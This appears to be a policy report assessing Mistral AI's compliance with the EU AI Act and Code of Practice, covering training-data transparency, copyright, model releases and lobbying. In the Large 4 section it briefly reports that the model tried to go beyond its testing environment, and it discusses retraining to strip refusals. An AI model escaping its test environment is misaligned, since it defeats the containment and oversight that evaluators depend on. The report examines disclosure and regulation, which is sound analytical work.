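| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias (France) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha (Germany) | A+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
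| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The grades are not legal rulings, and the comparison with the best developers is not entirely fair to Mistral. Pleias, for example, trains on public-domain or openly licensed text, so it risks little by naming its sources. But Aleph Alpha, which lobbied alongside Mistral in 2023, also received an A+ for transparency. This suggests that a commercial developer can disclose more than Mistral does.

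AIAL could not find summaries for 46 models that it thinks need one, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic, and two from Mistral, the coding models Devstral 2 and Devstral Small. AIAL calls this list preliminary. Devstral 2 is the clearer case because Mistral released it in December 2025. Devstral Small has more than one version, and those released before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

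### Copyright policy and complaints

In the summary for Ministral 3 3B, Mistral AI writes that its crawlers are designed to follow robots.txt, use lawfully accessible sources and not get around technical barriers. It also says that its contracts with data suppliers respect opt-outs. This description matches several of the Code's requirements, but it comes from the company itself, and outsiders cannot easily check it without knowing the crawlers' names.

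The field for crawler names is blank, but Mistral refers readers to its documentation website for more, so the blank does not prove that the company has broken its commitment to publish information about its crawlers.

There is little good evidence about the contact for copyright complaints. *Training Data Sources*, an anonymous web page, reports that Mistral has a public copyright policy that includes a way to report infringement. The page is not very reliable, since it also claims Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B under a more restrictive licence than Mistral 7B, when both have the same licence.

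Mistral AI's *How does Mistral comply with the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)?* lists contacts for authorities and users, and explains how to report illegal content. These fulfil duties under the DSA rather than the AI Act, and may be of little help to an author who objects to how Mistral trained a model but has no particular output to report. It is therefore unclear whether Mistral has provided the contact the Code calls for.

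### Large 3

If Large 3 has no systemic risk, its open-source licence exempts Mistral from writing documentation for the AI Office or for companies that use the model. The download on Mistral's legal website may therefore go beyond what the law requires, depending on what it contains.

In spring 2026, the European Open Source AI Index found no public training code, research paper or datasheet (a structured description of the training data) for Large 3, and described the model card as mainly about running the model. The Index's link to the card leads to a model from another company, MiniMax, so its description may be wrong. If it is right, the ten-person recruitment company would have learned how to run Large 3 but not how fairly it treats applicants.

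When Mistral launched the model, it promised customers "the transparency and control of open-source models" (Mistral AI, *Mistral 3*). Liesenfeld (2025), who works on the Index, accused the company of "open-washing" because it had released the weights but not the training data. He conceded that the release filled a gap for powerful European models, but argued that performance and compliance could not be properly tested without documented data.

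Liesenfeld goes too far, because anyone can download Large 3 and test how it behaves. This is how outsiders learned that the model did badly on the safety benchmarks in the Future of Life Institute's index. But without the training data, they cannot rule out that Mistral trained the model on questions from a test, which would make the model's score on that test misleading.

Mistral does not appear to have announced any outside safety testing before it released Large 3. This is not evidence of a breach, because the Act requires no such tests for models in the lower tier and the Seoul commitments are voluntary.

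### Is Medium 3.5 a new model?

Mistral released Medium 3.5 on 29 April 2026. A few weeks later, its legal page had no documentation to download. AIAL does not include the model in its list of models with a training summary or in its list of models missing one.

Mistral may believe that the summary is not due yet. It lists Medium 3.5 as a version of Medium 3.0, which it released in May 2025. If the two count as the same model, Medium 3.5 would share Medium 3.0's August 2027 deadline.

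The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as a single model. Whether Medium 3.5 counts as the same model as Medium 3.0 therefore depends on whether Mistral built it from Medium 3.0 or pretrained it from scratch. Mistral's page for Large 3 uses the label "Model Version" for a variant trained from the base model, which suggests that Medium 3.5 was also trained from an older model. NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* describes it as a "merged model" that combines instruction-following, reasoning and coding, with a newly trained component for images. Neither source shows whether the language component came from an older model.

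Medium 3.5 could also have systemic risk. It uses all of its 128 billion parameters for every token, so by the standard formula its training would reach 10^25 FLOP, the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, after about 13 trillion tokens. Large 3 would need about three times as many. Mistral has not published how many tokens it used to train Medium 3.5, but it trained the much smaller Ministral 3 3B on a dataset of more than 10 trillion.

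If Medium 3.5 is a new model above the threshold, Mistral should have notified the Commission and followed the whole safety chapter before releasing it. If it is a version of Medium 3.0, Mistral has until 2027 to comply. Mistral's classification suggests it considers the model below the threshold, but the company has published no figures to support that.

Mistral does not appear to have announced outside safety tests for this model either.

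### Large 4 and the risks of a cyber-defence model

European institutions wanted a model like Large 4 before Mistral released it. Anthropic had refused to give EU regulators access to Mythos, and in May 2026 Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported that Mistral was said to be discussing a similar model with European banks.

When Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October, it promoted the model's cyber-defence abilities and said organisations could run it on their own computers, according to Euronews. This lets a bank search its code for flaws without showing the code to a foreign company, but it also lets a criminal search stolen code without Mistral noticing.

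Besides the outside security tests and the refusal training, Mistral's main precaution was to hold back Large 4's weights for 23 days. During that time it offered the model only through its own servers, where it could watch for misuse and cut off users.

That control ended on 29 October. If someone retrains the downloaded model to stop refusing requests, the result may be close to the less restricted version that Mistral gave only to vetted partners, unless that version also has abilities the public one lacks. Mistral does not appear to have explained how the two versions differ.

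The delay was still useful because it gave defenders more than three weeks with the less restricted version to look for flaws before attackers could download the model. Mistral could have called off the release if the testers had found something alarming. The release may also have added little danger, because several Chinese open models with higher general scores were already available. But Large 4 did very well on one test of reproducing and repairing software flaws, which makes that harder to assume.

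Mistral also disclosed that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment. But it has apparently not published a detailed account of the attempt, the outside testers' findings, or a test of what Large 4 can do with its refusals removed. Outsiders can see that Mistral was careful, but they need this information to judge whether the release was safe.

Large 4 is new enough that Mistral had to publish a training summary at release. In early December, five weeks after the release of the weights, AIAL listed the model neither among those with a summary nor among those missing one, so the researchers may not have checked yet.

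If Large 4 has systemic risk, Mistral also needs a Safety and Security Framework that identifies, among other things, who at the company oversees risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. The European Commission study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers these roles and includes a checklist for developers. It came out on 28 October, a day before Mistral released the weights. Mistral has not said publicly who holds these roles, and the Code does not require it to.

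### Supervision since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said it had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The demands came a few weeks after cybersecurity incidents at several large AI companies.

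Virkkunen did not say which companies had received the requests, and Mistral does not appear to have said whether it was one of them. It would be a little surprising if the Commission had asked leading developers about copyright but not Mistral, the most prominent one in the EU. Mistral seems less likely to have received the safety questions, because the incidents that preceded them happened elsewhere and it had not yet released Large 4. Both points are guesses, and a request would not mean the Commission suspects Mistral of a breach.

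According to AIAL, which cites Euractiv, the AI Office is also investigating whether developers have complied with the duty to publish training summaries. Mistral is probably most exposed on this duty, because anyone can compare its summaries with the template and see that crawler names and domains are missing. The Commission has not published any decision clearing Mistral or finding it in breach.

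The AI Office would find Mistral's safety work harder to judge. Martino Lena argues that the Code lets developers decide what information is relevant and how to describe it, so a company can comply while disclosing little. She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make these judgements, and have them explain each one. For Mistral, the list could include its decision that Large 4's test results were good enough to release the weights.

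Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. Mistral does not appear to have commented on the proposal.

### What Mistral now asks of the EU

Mistral set out its demands in its policy playbook, *European AI*. It must have finished the document between 11 December 2025 and 7 April 2026, while the EU was negotiating the Digital Omnibus.

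Besides simpler rules, Mistral AI proposes a single online portal where developers could produce standard reports for both the AI Act and data protection law. But much of the playbook is about using public money and law to create demand for European AI. Mistral wants:

- EU institutions to use European AI unless no viable European alternative exists, and to spend at least €20 million a year on it;
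- public buyers in strategic sectors to prefer companies that Europeans control;
- a 20% tax credit for businesses that use certified European AI infrastructure, and 30% for smaller firms and strategic sectors;
- developers in the EU to train their largest models only on certified infrastructure from companies established there.

Mistral would gain from all of these proposals, as it sells models and computing power. Its American investors would not disqualify it from the procurement preference, because the test is who controls a company, not who owns shares in it. The proposal on training would also rely on a computing threshold that the playbook does not specify.

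In one case Mistral asks for more regulation. It wants AI companies with annual revenue above €500 million to publish independently verified assessments of their environmental impact before they can win public contracts. The assessments would become part of the documentation required by Article 53. Mistral had already announced its own "contribution to a global environmental standard for AI" in July 2025.

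Its most important proposal for authors and publishers is the levy. Mensch considers the current opt-out system unworkable and also promoted the levy in the Financial Times. According to ITPro, he complained there that Chinese companies train on European works with little regard for copyright, while a fragmented legal environment holds European developers back.

Under the levy, every company selling AI models in Europe, including foreign ones, would pay a share of its revenue into a European fund for new cultural work. In return, the law would protect AI companies from liability for training on anything accessible on the web. The playbook does not suggest a rate.

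This could help creators who get nothing under the current system because they can't afford to negotiate a licence or sue. But the regional newspaper would lose much of its power to refuse. Today it can opt out and sue a company that ignores the opt-out. Under Mistral's proposal, the company would apparently face no liability even if the newspaper had opted out, and the newspaper would receive money only if the fund chose to support it. Mistral AI says licensing should continue alongside the levy. Companies would still have to pay for archives that are not online, but they would have much less reason to pay for articles they could safely copy from the web.

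Mistral also opposes calls to slow down frontier AI, and in November Mensch urged EU leaders to move faster. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Mistral does not appear to have made a similar commitment. Mensch may be right that his rivals have been negligent and stand to gain from a slowdown, but that is not an argument against outside evaluators, who could also uncover negligence.
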